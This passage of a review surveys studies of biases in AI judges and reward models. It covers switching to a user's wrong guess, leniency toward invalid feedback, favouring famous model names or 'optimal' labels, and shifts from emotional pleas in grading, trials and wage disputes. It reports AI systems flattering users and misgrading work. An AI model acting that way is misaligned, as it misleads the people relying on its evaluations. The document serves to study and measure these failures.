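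Bluntness also involves confidence. Blunt people tend to leave out hedges such as "perhaps" and "it might be worth checking", and judges seem to prefer text without them. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote scientific papers to change how authoritative they sounded while preserving the scientific content. Language models reviewing the papers substantially preferred the high-confidence versions, often by enough to move a paper across the line between rejection and acceptance. A blunt answer's certainty could therefore offset the penalty for its rudeness. The two code reviews above are equally certain and differ only in courtesy. An experiment on bluntness would need to vary certainty and courtesy separately, or it would measure the sum of two effects that may have opposite signs.

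### Corrections, refusals and critical papers

Tests where an answer contradicts the user give evidence that an answer can lose points for its message. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models with a question followed by the user's guess, in the form "I think the answer is...". The model then scores two replies, one that gives the user's answer and one that gives another. Both use the same wording, "The answer is...", so neither is warmer or ruder. The table shows how often reward models that had been right switched to the user's suggestion.

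| Reward model | School maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 55.3% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 34.6% | 33.6% | 54.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 30.5% |

The larger of the two Skywork-Qwen models gave way to the user's guess less often than the smaller one on all four question sets. Size isn't the only factor, since two Llama-based models of the same size differ by 15 to 26 points depending on the set. The rates also don't prove an aversion to correcting people, because a user's guess is weak evidence about the right answer, and a reward model that can't solve the problem may reasonably use it. That explanation is weaker here because the models had been right before the guess appeared.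 In the code-review example, a reward model with this weakness would score the approving review higher if the student had written "I think my program is correct", however politely the other reviewers made their point.

The grading instruction may by itself make a judge prefer warm answers to critical ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tests for this by showing a language model pairs of replies, one that inappropriately agrees or validates and one that corrects errors respectfully. The model has to predict which reply a judge would prefer if that judge strongly prioritised a particular value. If it predicts the validating reply, a rubric that rewards that value will favour sycophancy even when the judge applies it faithfully. Changing the judge would not help, so the rubric has to be rewritten.

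*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) examined refusals, another kind of unwelcome message. Model judges rated ethical refusals, such as "I can't help with that because it may be harmful", significantly more favourably than human users did. There was no such gap for technical refusals, such as "I can't answer because I lack real-time data". Both kinds deny the user an answer, so the gap seems to depend on the reason given. The study compared judges with users, so a judge could still rate a refusal below a helpful answer. But a general bias against refusals would have made judges' ratings lower than users', or at least no higher.

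*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that AI judges punish negative content. The study simulated peer review at a conference, with DeepSeek-R1 reviewing 100 papers by people and a set that a language model had written from the same keywords. Papers with an average score below 6 out of 10 went through up to five rounds of revision. After these rounds, all the machine-written papers had passed, but 5% of the human papers had not. Low-scoring human papers were disproportionately about biases, risks, adversarial attacks and limitations. Human papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more negative keywords. Machine-written papers, whose abstracts were consistently positive in sentiment, scored higher when their abstracts contained more of these keywords. Li and colleagues conclude that framing a critical topic negatively lowers the score and framing it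 positively raises it.

The data fit this explanation only partly. Among the human papers, abstracts with more negative keywords had a more positive sentiment, so the papers that lost points weren't the ones with the most negative abstracts. The researchers also compared different papers, and a paper about risk may differ from a paper about image generation in many ways besides its framing. Human reviewers at the real conference also had reservations about the persistently rejected papers, giving them about 5 out of 10, though they accepted one. Wording did have some effect on its own. When a language model polished 40% of the text of human papers and preserved the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. An experiment that described the same finding once as a danger and once as an opportunity would show whether the framing matters.

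AI judges may also mark authors down for admitting the weaknesses of their own work. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models raised author-stated limitations in their reviews far more often than human reviewers did, and *Prestige over merit* (2025) lists a bias against honest disclosure among the documented risks. A reviewer that struggles to find a paper's faults may simply repeat the ones the authors have listed, because these are the easiest to find, so the pattern need not come from a reaction to negative statements.

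### When a judge marks down the position

A judge may also penalise a message because it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Findings of ACL 2026), Zahraei, Wang and colleagues asked fifteen models to rate how persuasive texts are on a scale from 1 to 7. The study covers 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims, and some of the texts are single sentences. "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" received a 1. "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" received a 6, and the judging model credited it with "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus" although the sentence contains no evidence. Human raters gave both sentences a 1.

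Each harmful claim and its negated version have the same tone and differ by one word. Across the models, the negated versions scored higher, by 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B and by about 2.5 for DeepSeek v3.2 and Aya-Expanse-8B. The largest gap in any condition was 3.4 points. The researchers tried four versions of the instruction, including one that told the judge to assess the rhetoric whether or not it agreed, and none removed the gap for harmful claims and misinformation. In 88% of the failures they analysed, the judge noted the lack of evidence but still gave a high score.

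The judges may have found some statements more persuasive because they were true. To rule this out, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model on 1,002 documents that praised him. The model's rating of the sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. When they trained the model on 836 critical documents instead, its rating of "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7, and its rating of "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" fell from 7 to 1. The average shifts were smaller, between about 1 and 1.7 points. Because Anvik is invented, the truth of the statements can't explain these shifts, so the training must have caused them.

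In the critical version of this experiment, the judge rewarded an accusation and punished a compliment, the opposite of what a simple preference for positive content would produce. In the bleach example, a judge also rewarded a sentence that denies something. So when a judge marks down a critical answer, it may be because the judge believes the answer is wrong, and the same judge may reward equally harsh criticism of something it disapproves of. In the code-review example, a judge convinced that the student's program works would mark down both correct reviews, and making the second one warmer might not raise its score.

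The same bias appeared when Zahraei and colleagues had models grade essays and debates. Gemma-2-9B gave well-written essays 3.40 points less when they ended in a harmful conclusion, GPT-4o mini 2.76 points less, and Llama-3.1-8B only 0.24 points less. In debates where both speeches had the same structure, the speaker on the true side scored 0.36 to 2.22 points higher among the models with listed results. Asking the judge to reason first often increased the bias. For OLMo-3-7B, the gap in debates about harmful claims grew from 0.36 to 2.86 points.

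Using the same structure on both sides also avoids a problem with machine-written arguments. As the title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* states, models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. If a language model writes the arguments for both sides, the side it disbelieves may get weaker arguments, and a lower grade for them would be fair. The single-sentence pairs avoid this problem because they contain no arguments.

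### Leniency towards faulty feedback

The best evidence of leniency comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a National University of Singapore study of 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models corrected each program and wrote comments on individual lines to help the student. The same models then judged the comments, including their own, as valid or invalid. The judges had instructions to identify the student's mistakes first, compare the program with the corrected version, and then check each comment.

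Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, counting a comment as invalid if it gave incorrect advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but typically fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this asymmetry "agreeableness bias".

High overall accuracy hides the problem, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Let $g$ be the share of comments that are valid, $v^+$ the share of valid comments that the judge accepts, and $v^-$ the share of invalid comments that it rejects. The share of comments that the judge calls valid is then

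$$P = g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-).$$

With $g = 0.925$, $v^+ = 0.96$ and $v^- = 0.25$, the judge calls 94.4% of the comments valid, close to the true 92.5%, and 90.7% of its verdicts are correct. Yet it accepts three out of four faulty comments, and a judge that approved every comment would be right 92.5% of the time.

Jain and colleagues use the word "agreeableness", which suggests a reluctance to criticise, but the judges may have failed to see the faults. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all fourteen judges. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. When four votes were enough to reject a comment, the share rose only to 30.9%, while the group still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. If most judges had noticed the errors and held back, a low threshold should have caught more of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but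 also 16.2% of the valid ones. The gap between these rates is 37 points, compared with 21 for a judge that rejects 25% of the invalid comments and 4% of the valid ones, so Gemini was also better at telling good comments from bad.

Leniency in this sense has little to do with a preference for warm wording. The researchers never varied the tone of the comments, and each judge decided whether a single comment was valid instead of choosing between two. A lenient judge would approve the review that blames the wrong line whether it was blunt or warm, while a strict judge could still favor warmth by rejecting fewer of the friendly faulty reviews. The two tendencies may also interact, since language models usually write polite comments, and the politeness may have led judges to approve some faulty ones. The instruction also attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, which could have made them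 seem more authoritative. Jain and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

In peer review, AI judges are lenient mostly towards weak papers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared GPT-5-mini with human reviewers on 1,441 papers from two machine-learning conferences. The model inflated the ratings of weaker papers, while its ratings of stronger papers were closer to the human ones. Rating compression, in which a reviewer gives nearly every paper a similar score, could explain part of this. *Prestige over merit* cites an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, which found that ratings in reviews written entirely by language models were so compressed that they failed to separate good papers from bad. Compression raises the scores of weak papers even if the model does not favour them, but it should also lower the scores of the best.

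Leniency also varies between models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted reviews containing phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", although the instruction had not asked for a recommendation. These phrases appeared in 94% of Llama's 50 reviews, 42% of Qwen's 50 and 32% of GPT's 50, compared with 23% of the 192 written by people. A reviewer can write warmly and still give a low score, but the study also found that the models gave systematically higher ratings than human reviewers.

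Judges aren't lenient towards everyone, however. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), people and a language model rated feedback on students' work, some written by teaching assistants and some by the model. The model rated its own feedback higher than people did and the teaching assistants' feedback lower. On acknowledgment, it gave the assistants too little credit and itself too much. A general reluctance to criticise would have raised both ratings, so this result looks more like a preference for the model's own writing. Every comment in the Singapore study came from a language model, so it is unclear whether the same judges would have approved as many faulty comments by a human teacher.

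## How the names of models change verdicts, the effect called compassion fade

If the prompt attributes one answer to GPT-5.6 and the other to Llama-2-7B, an AI judge may prefer the one credited to the stronger model even when it is worse. Researchers call this compassion fade. The effect was small in the judges of 2024 and is smaller still in most judges of 2026, though some typed decision models do favor answers attributed to famous models. Labels that directly praise an answer, such as "optimal", have a larger effect.

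### A borrowed term

The term "compassion fade" comes from psychology. A donor shows the effect if they give $20 after reading about one hungry child but only $10 after reading about eight. Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues wrote about the effect in 2014, and Marcus Butts and colleagues reviewed the research in 2019.

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave the term "compassion fade" a new meaning for CoBBLEr, their benchmark of six biases in model judges. They use it for a change in a judge's verdicts when real model names replace aliases such as "System Star". Ye and colleagues kept this definition in CALM.

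The name "compassion fade", borrowed from psychology, is misleading because these tests involve no victims. The only link seems to be that the psychological effect concerns identifiable people and CoBBLEr concerns identifiable models. A model's name can add the model's reputation to a prompt.

### CoBBLEr's test

Koo and colleagues had 16 models answer 50 questions and then judge the answers in pairs, with each judge seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often a judge picked whichever answer came first both times, and how often it picked whichever came last both times. These choices are driven by position, and a judge that picked at random would make one or the other in about half of the pairs.

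GPT-4 chose by position in 23% of pairs when the models being compared had aliases, and in 79% when they had their real names. ChatGPT's rate rose from 41% to 66%. The rate fell for some smaller models, such as Alpaca (from 82% to 52%) and Vicuna (from 49% to 32%). Koo and colleagues concluded that real names dramatically influenced all the models.

However, these numbers don't show that judges favour famous names. A judge that always chose the more famous model would pick the same answer in both orders, so its share of position-driven choices would be zero. GPT-4's share rose when it saw real names. Its rate of preferring its own answers also fell, from 0.78 with aliases to 0.06 with real names, below the 0.24 expected from random choice. Koo and colleagues suggest that the stronger position bias may explain this fall, and they acknowledge that real names may work much like random ones.

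Koo and colleagues compared the judges with random choice, not with repeated runs of the same prompt, so ordinary inconsistency may account for some of the differences. They also did not measure this bias in people, though they did measure several of the others. CoBBLEr is now mainly of historical interest, because its judges date from 2023 and early 2024 and some of them often failed to return a valid verdict.

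### Most of the effect in CALM was inconsistency

Ye and colleagues tested how model names change verdicts on 439 pairs of answers to everyday user questions. The table gives each judge's robustness rate (RR) and its consistency rate (CR) on the same questions. The last column is the excess, CR minus RR.

| Judge | RR with model names | CR | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.862 | 0.906 | 0.044 |
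| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.858 | 0.856 | −0.002 |
| GPT-4o | 0.868 | 0.925 | 0.057 |
| GLM-4 | 0.835 | 0.884 | 0.049 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.875 | 0.915 | 0.040 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.027 |

Going by RR alone, names appear to change 12 to 17 verdicts in 100. But the same judges changed 8 to 14 verdicts in 100 when given the same prompt again, so chance explains more than half of the changes for every judge, and all of them for GPT-4-Turbo. The excess over chance underestimates the effect of names in inconsistent judges, but correcting for this raises GPT-4o's value only from 0.057 to 0.067.

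With 439 pairs, each excess has a margin of error of up to four or five points, so most of these values are hard to distinguish from zero. Five of the six are positive, which suggests a small real effect. Ye and colleagues don't report which names they put on which answers, so the direction of the effect is unknown.

They also asked two models to look for bias in judging prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet spotted the problem with names in 96% of cases, while GPT-4-Turbo spotted it in 48% and found no bias at all in 34%. Yet GPT-4-Turbo was the judge least affected by names. In this test, the model that was better at spotting the problem was not better at resisting it, though two models are too few to establish a pattern.

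### A famous name on the worse answer

In their October 2026 rerun, Lukassen and colleagues gave the worse answer the name of a strong current model (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) and the better answer the name of an older, weaker one (Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 or Mistral-7B). A judge that followed the models' reputations would therefore always choose the worse answer. In the question about the distance to Paris, for example, the better answer was labelled Mistral-7B and the worse one Claude Opus 5.5. The names also replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" in the judge's instruction, which still told it not to favour certain names.

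The table shows the excess and the change in the share of verdicts for the worse answer once it carried the famous name.

| Judge | Excess, verdicts per 100 | Change in share for the worse answer, points |
|---|---|---|
| **Model judges of 2024** | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | +2 |
| **Model judges of 2026** | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | +1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | +1 |
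| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 | −3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | +10 |
| **Typed decision models** | | |
| Jev 1.13 | 2 | +1 |
| Kev 4B | 15 | +13 |
| Tev1 4B | 21 | +13 |
| Solar Decide | 8 | +9 |
| D1 | 8 | +2 |
| Perplexity Decider | 4 | +2 |
| Clef | 5 | +3 |
| Clef Flash | 7 | +4 |

None of the five model judges of 2026 met the study's criterion for a bias. Claude Haiku 5.5 came closest, but the lower end of the 95% interval for its excess was 3 verdicts per 100, below the threshold of 5. For the other four, the excess was not statistically significant. Three of the eight typed decision models met the criterion. Two of them, Tev1 and Kev, would also meet it at a threshold of 10 per 100, while the third passed only narrowly. The count of three rises to five when the request puts the question and the answers in separate fields, and to six when the model also answers a separate question for each criterion.

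The excess counts changes in both directions, so a judge can have a large excess without favouring famous models. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 10 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, but the changes towards and away from the famous model nearly cancelled out. Tev1 does tend to favour the famous model. It repeats all its verdicts on identical prompts, so the names must have caused all 21 changes. About 17 of these went to the famous model and about 4 went the other way.

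Claude Haiku 5.5 is an exception that the criterion misses. It changed about 9 verdicts in 100 on plain repetition and about 15 when names were present. Random changes would have roughly cancelled out, but 12 or 13 of those 15 favoured the famous name. The net shift of 10 points over 439 pairs is too large to be luck. The number of changed verdicts rose by only about 6 points, probably because chance and the names affected the same close calls. Of the 2026 model judges, only Haiku clearly favoured models with a reputation.

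Names change verdicts far less than tone does. For the 2026 model judges, the median excess is 2 verdicts per 100 with names and 35 with emotional rewrites. The two tests use different questions, but the gap would probably be larger if they used the same ones, because the pairs in the name test are closer in quality, which should make judges easier to sway.

As with tone, names can change a score without changing the verdict. The famous name raised the median typed decision model's probability for the worse answer by 0.04, and Tev1's by 0.11. In 20% of the prompts where the verdict stayed the same, the probability still moved by more than 0.10. There is little sign that the models react to the same questions, because the rank correlation between two models' reactions averaged only 0.14, compared with 0.57 for tone.

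Following a name may not always be a mistake. GPT-5.6 usually writes better answers than Llama-2-7B, and the typed decision models agreed with the dataset's preferred answer in only 65 to 78% of the original pairs. A judge that can't separate two answers might reasonably favor the stronger author. But most such tests are meant to find out which model is better, and a judge that relies on reputations will tend to confirm the existing ranking. This would hurt a new model from an unknown developer most. The rerun also can't show whether judges favor the strong name or penalize the weak one, because both names appear in every altered prompt.

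### Quality labels are stronger than names

In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) studied labels that state how good something is. They gave judges seven attack graphs, which map the steps an attacker could take to reach a target, such as a company's database. Each step lists the security measures that could block it. A defence strategy is a set of measures that fits a budget, and the best one leaves the attacker with the lowest chance of success.

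The researchers used an optimisation program to compute the best strategy for each graph and budget. They also searched for a deliberately poor strategy that still spent at least 80% of the budget. Four judges (ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.1) rated these and six other strategies from "very bad" (1) to "excellent" (6). With neutral labels such as "defender_A", the best strategy averaged 4.82 and the poor one 1.76.

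When the researchers labelled the poor strategy "optimal defender", its average score rose to 3.44. The same label raised the best strategy's score by 0.98 points. Labelling the best strategy "poor strategy" lowered its score by only 0.44 points, even though it had much more room to fall than to rise.

The wording of the judge's task determined whether the label could close the gap with the best strategy. The table compares three versions.

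| Task for the judge | Poor strategy, neutral label | Poor strategy, labelled "optimal defender" | Best strategy, neutral label | Cases where the labelled poor strategy scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how far the strategy reduces risk | 1.76 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 26% |
| Consider the strength of the measures, cost and coverage | 2.17 | 4.40 | 4.59 | 43% |
| The same, with numerical scores | 3.32 | 5.30 | 4.74 | 71% |

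The poor strategy scored about as well as the best one only in the version that didn't mention risk. When the task was to rate risk reduction, the label raised the poor strategy's score a lot, but it still scored clearly below the best one. With numerical scores, the poor strategy scored higher. The label seems to have more influence when the criterion is vague.

A label such as "optimal defender" is itself a verdict, whereas a name such as GPT-5.6 only identifies an author and can influence the grade only if the judge associates that author with good work. The label could also be useful information, since someone who writes "optimal" in a prompt may have worked out which strategy is best. These judges had reason to rely on a hint because it is difficult to estimate an attacker's best remaining route from rough ratings such as "high" and "medium".

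In this respect, a quality label resembles the claim that 90% of people prefer one answer. Lukassen and colleagues found that their 2026 model judges mostly resisted such claims, with an excess of 1 to 6 verdicts per 100. On the Paris question, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that "popularity is not a measure of accuracy" and kept its verdict. The cybersecurity judges may have behaved differently because of the difficulty of the task, the use of ratings instead of pairs, or the label itself. The two studies differ in all three, so comparing them can't show which of these matter.

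Malacaria and Zhang also tested names on the same task with the same judges. They swapped the names on four strategies that language models had written, so that each judge saw its own name on another model's work. ChatGPT's ratings for the strategy with its own name rose by 0.33 points and Claude's by 0.11, while Gemini's fell by 0.26 and Grok's by 0.19. The average change was zero. The label "optimal defender" changed the poor strategy's rating by 1.68 points, so in this setting a claim about quality had a much larger effect than a name. All four names belong to leading models, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a famous name and an obscure one.

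### What a test of the original effect needs

None of these experiments involves people in need, so they can't show whether a language model's ratings follow the psychological pattern. A test would have to vary the number of victims. Suppose a charity asks a model to score two funding appeals. One describes Amina, a seven-year-old who needs an operation. The other describes Amina and seven other children who need the same operation, each with a name and an age, at the same total cost. A model with compassion fade in the original sense would give the appeal for eight children a lower score.

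The researchers would also need versions without names and ages. People tend to help one identified person more readily than a large anonymous group, which psychologists call the identifiable-victim effect. An appeal for one named child differs from an appeal for "eight children" in both the number of victims and how much the reader knows about them, so comparing only these two could not separate the two effects.

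As with empathy grading, the robustness rate would be a poor measure here, because the number of children who get an operation matters to which appeal deserves the money. A model that ignored the other seven children would get a perfect rate. The researchers would instead have to decide in advance how much higher the larger appeal should score, then measure how far the model falls short.

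## Emotional appeals and sympathetic stories in the case being judged

Many things people ask models to judge, such as funding appeals for sick children, complaints, court cases and quarrels between friends, are emotional because of their subject, even when the writer uses plain words. Suppose a model has to decide whether a cashier stole $900 from the till. The cashier may beg for mercy in her statement, the case file may describe her as the mother of a sick child, and the manager who writes the instruction may add that his own job depends on the answer, but none of this changes whether she took the money.

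In the published tests, sympathetic details mostly don't change models' judgments when there is a clear legal rule to apply. They seem to have more effect on open questions, such as whether someone behaved badly. An emotional statement can make a model's judgment harsher as well as more lenient. This pattern is tentative because the studies use different models and tasks.

### Pleas from the person being graded

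In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions to maths problems and had models score them from 0 to 5. Across the 24 combinations of four judges and six problem sets, flattery raised the average score in about two thirds, while appeals to pity raised it in only 7.

A sentence with no effect would raise the average about half the time by chance, so pleas for pity lowered scores more often than they raised them. They never changed an average by more than 4%. Without the pleas, the judges gave the wrong solutions an average of 2.6 to 4.4 points out of 5, depending on the judge and the problems. Some of that may be fair partial credit, but leniency towards wrong answers probably distorts these grades more than pleas do.

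The four judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Qwen 2.5 models, so the result may not hold for the judges of 2026. Hwang and colleagues say hiring still needs testing. A plea may work better there than in maths, where a judge has a firmer standard.

### Guilt and sentence

A plea is irrelevant to a maths grade, but some sad facts matter in court, depending on the question the judge has to answer. The table sorts some facts about the cashier, but it is simplified because the law differs between countries.

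| Fact in the case file | Does it bear on guilt? | Does it bear on the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| She spent the money on medicine for her son | Usually not | Often |
| She believed the manager had agreed to lend her the money | Yes, because she may not have meant to steal | Yes, if the court convicts her anyway |
| She has apologised and repaid half | Only if the apology admits the theft | Often |
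| The prosecutor calls her "heartless" | No | No |

The supposed loan invites sympathy, but it is also a defence, so it can properly change the verdict. A researcher who added it to the file would be wrong to count every changed verdict as bias. A fair test of guilt needs a detail like the medicine, which does not affect the elements of the crime. The robustness rate (RR) works for such a detail.

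The robustness rate (RR) doesn't work for the length of the cashier's prison sentence. Suppose experienced judges would give her six months if they didn't know her son was sick and four months if they did. Model A gives her six months in both cases, while Model B gives her six months when the case leaves out the son's illness and one month when it mentions it. Model A has a perfect RR, but its sentence is two months too long when the illness is mentioned, and Model B's is three months too short. To detect either error, the researcher needs a reference for how much the son's illness should reduce the sentence.

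*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (accepted by *Justice Quarterly* for 2026) compares the sentences given by models and by individual judges with the judges' average sentence. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the researchers suggest that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately. Averaging reduces the effect of individual judges' quirks, but it keeps any mistake they share. If most judges are too lenient with defendants who cry, a model that matches their average will be too.

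### A war-crimes appeal with a sympathetic defendant

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal modelled on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed the experiment for people, and 31 US federal judges had taken part. The file has four versions, in which the defendant is portrayed either sympathetically or unsympathetically and the lower court's decision either agrees or conflicts with precedent. Comparing the sympathetic versions with the unsympathetic ones gives the effect of sympathy, and comparing the versions that agree with precedent with those that conflict with it gives the effect of precedent.

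GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent but not on sympathy, and law students had behaved much the same way. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern. Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* reports that GPT followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%. The human result is less certain, because 31 judges spread over four versions leaves only about eight for each. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner put the effect modestly. The defendant's attributes influenced the judges "at the margins", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

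Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy, but its decisions stayed the same. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. These explanations are weaker evidence than the unchanged decisions, since Posner warned in the lecture that a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its decisions.

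Newer models seem to behave the same way. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* summarises a follow-up paper by Posner and Saran, *Silicon Formalism*, in which GPT-5 and 61 federal judges decided a case about a passenger hurt in a car accident. The researchers varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened and what kind of legal rule applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, so sympathy can't have changed its decisions. The blog is a second-hand source, but Posner described a similar result in his lecture. In a dispute over which jurisdiction's law applied, AI models followed the rules without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

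Posner and Saran argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a morally bad outcome, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. They add that GPT-4o decided like the students, which makes it a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better at judging.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because judges may be better than students at most of the job and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personal qualities. The first argument depends on whether the sympathetic portrait showed that the conviction was unjust. If it did, a good judge might respond to it, but if it only made the defendant likeable, it should not have decided the appeal.

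Judges accept limits on their freedom to act on sympathy. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), a bankruptcy-law journal article, discusses the experiment. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, says that when the law and the evidence compel a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it." She also says that bankruptcy judges have some limited power to "do equity", or decide by fairness. In her account, sympathy counts where the law leaves room for it, a limit that a model could also learn to respect.

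### Emotional statements to a simulated jury

Jurors apply common sense more than precedent, so sympathy might have more influence on a model in that role. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested this with the JuryBench benchmark. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, each with two alternative defendants. It also wrote each defendant a statement of about 15 sentences meant to move the jury. A practising lawyer reviewed the material. Twenty models then played twelve jurors, who ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and decided every case with and without the statement. Each verdict has a severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

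The table shows six of the models. A negative number in the last column means that the statement made verdicts lighter on average.

| Model | Lighter verdict after the statement | Harsher verdict | Same verdict | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 5% | 80% | −0.55 |
| Grok-4.3 | 19% | 12% | 69% | −0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 7% | 86% | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 82% | +0.11 |
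| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 14% | 78% | +0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 11% | 19% | 70% | +0.59 |

The average verdict became harsher for 15 of the 20 models, but the average changes are small on a 15-point scale. The share of changed verdicts probably overstates the effect, because Wu doesn't subtract the changes that would occur if the same juror saw the same file twice. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the changes in the two directions nearly cancel out, as they would by chance. Chance can't easily explain the results for Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3, where one direction clearly dominates.

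The statements also contain factual claims as well as emotion. In a bribery case, a Claude Haiku 4.5 juror acquitted the defendant when it wasn't shown the statement and convicted him when it was, citing "his own admission" among other things. In another case, a woman says she stabbed her partner out of terror, but also that he came at her with a bottle, which supports self-defence. So a harsher or lighter verdict may be a reasonable response to new information.

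To isolate the emotion, Wu had the lawyer rate each statement from 1 to 5 for its emotional force $p$ and its remorse $q$. A third factor, background fit $M$, is the juror's political score multiplied by a score for which side the defendant's background appeals to. Both scores run from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal), so a juror at +3 and a defendant at −4 have a fit of −12. Wu then fitted this equation for each model:

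$$SE = \alpha + \beta_1 z(p) + \beta_2 z(q) + \beta_3 z(M)$$

Here $SE$ is the drop in severity after the statement, and $z$ puts the three factors on a common scale. A positive $\beta_1$ means more emotional statements get lighter verdicts. $\beta_1$ was positive for a modest majority of the models and negative for some, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse made no clear difference for half of the models. It helped defendants with DeepSeek V4 and the Gemini models but hurt them with Grok, whose jurors often treated regret as a confession.

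Background fit had the most consistent effect. It helped defendants with most models and significantly hurt them with none. A juror played by GPT-5 mini wrote, "As a mother I feel deep compassion", and believed the defendant's account. But the models had instructions to play people with particular politics and backgrounds, so this result mostly shows how the models predict such people would vote. The effect could mislead a lawyer who rehearses a trial with a simulated jury, but it is weak evidence of how the same models would judge without a role.

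The equation is further limited because it compares different statements, and a statement that a lawyer finds moving may also contain a better defence. A cleaner experiment would compare flat and emotional versions of the same facts and admissions, much like the tone rewrites of answers.

### Public anger and wage disputes

Sympathy can also come from outside the courtroom. In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much employers owed, using 10,000 real Chinese judgments about unpaid wages. In the baseline, the researchers instructed the models to apply labour law and disregard public sentiment. They then gave the models statistics on comments from Douyin, a Chinese video platform. For each of five topics, such as workers' income, the statistics covered the number of comments, the share that were negative, the level of engagement and the average number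 of replies.

The table shows the average award as a multiple of what the court awarded, calculated from the deviations that Xie and colleagues report.

| Model | Baseline | With comment statistics |
|---|---|---|
| farui-plus | 1.85 | 3.87 |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 2.26 | 2.46 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.82 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.52 | 1.78 |

All five models awarded too much from the start, and their awards then increased. Awards rose in 42 of the 45 combinations of model and occupation, but the size of the increase is less reliable than its direction because a few extreme awards can dominate an average. For farui-plus, a model made for legal work, the multiple rose from 1.37 to 16.68 for workers in elementary occupations but fell from 5.16 to 1.66 for service and sales workers.

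Xie and colleagues also divide each model's error when the statistics are included by its baseline error, and report average ratios between 62 and 560. These averages can exaggerate the effect, because the ratio becomes very large when the baseline award was nearly right. If a court awards 10,000 yuan and a model's award goes from 10,010 in the baseline to 12,000 with the statistics, the ratio is 2,000 divided by 10, or 200, although the award rose by only about a fifth.

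The models may also have awarded more because they lost the judicial context, which the comment statistics replaced in the prompt. Replacing that context with statistics about an unrelated topic would have shown how much of the rise came from public anger. The prompts contained numbers and topic names instead of angry comments, so the study is more a test of whether models follow public opinion than of whether a moving story sways them. The five models are small or old by the standards of 2026.

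### Quarrels and victims

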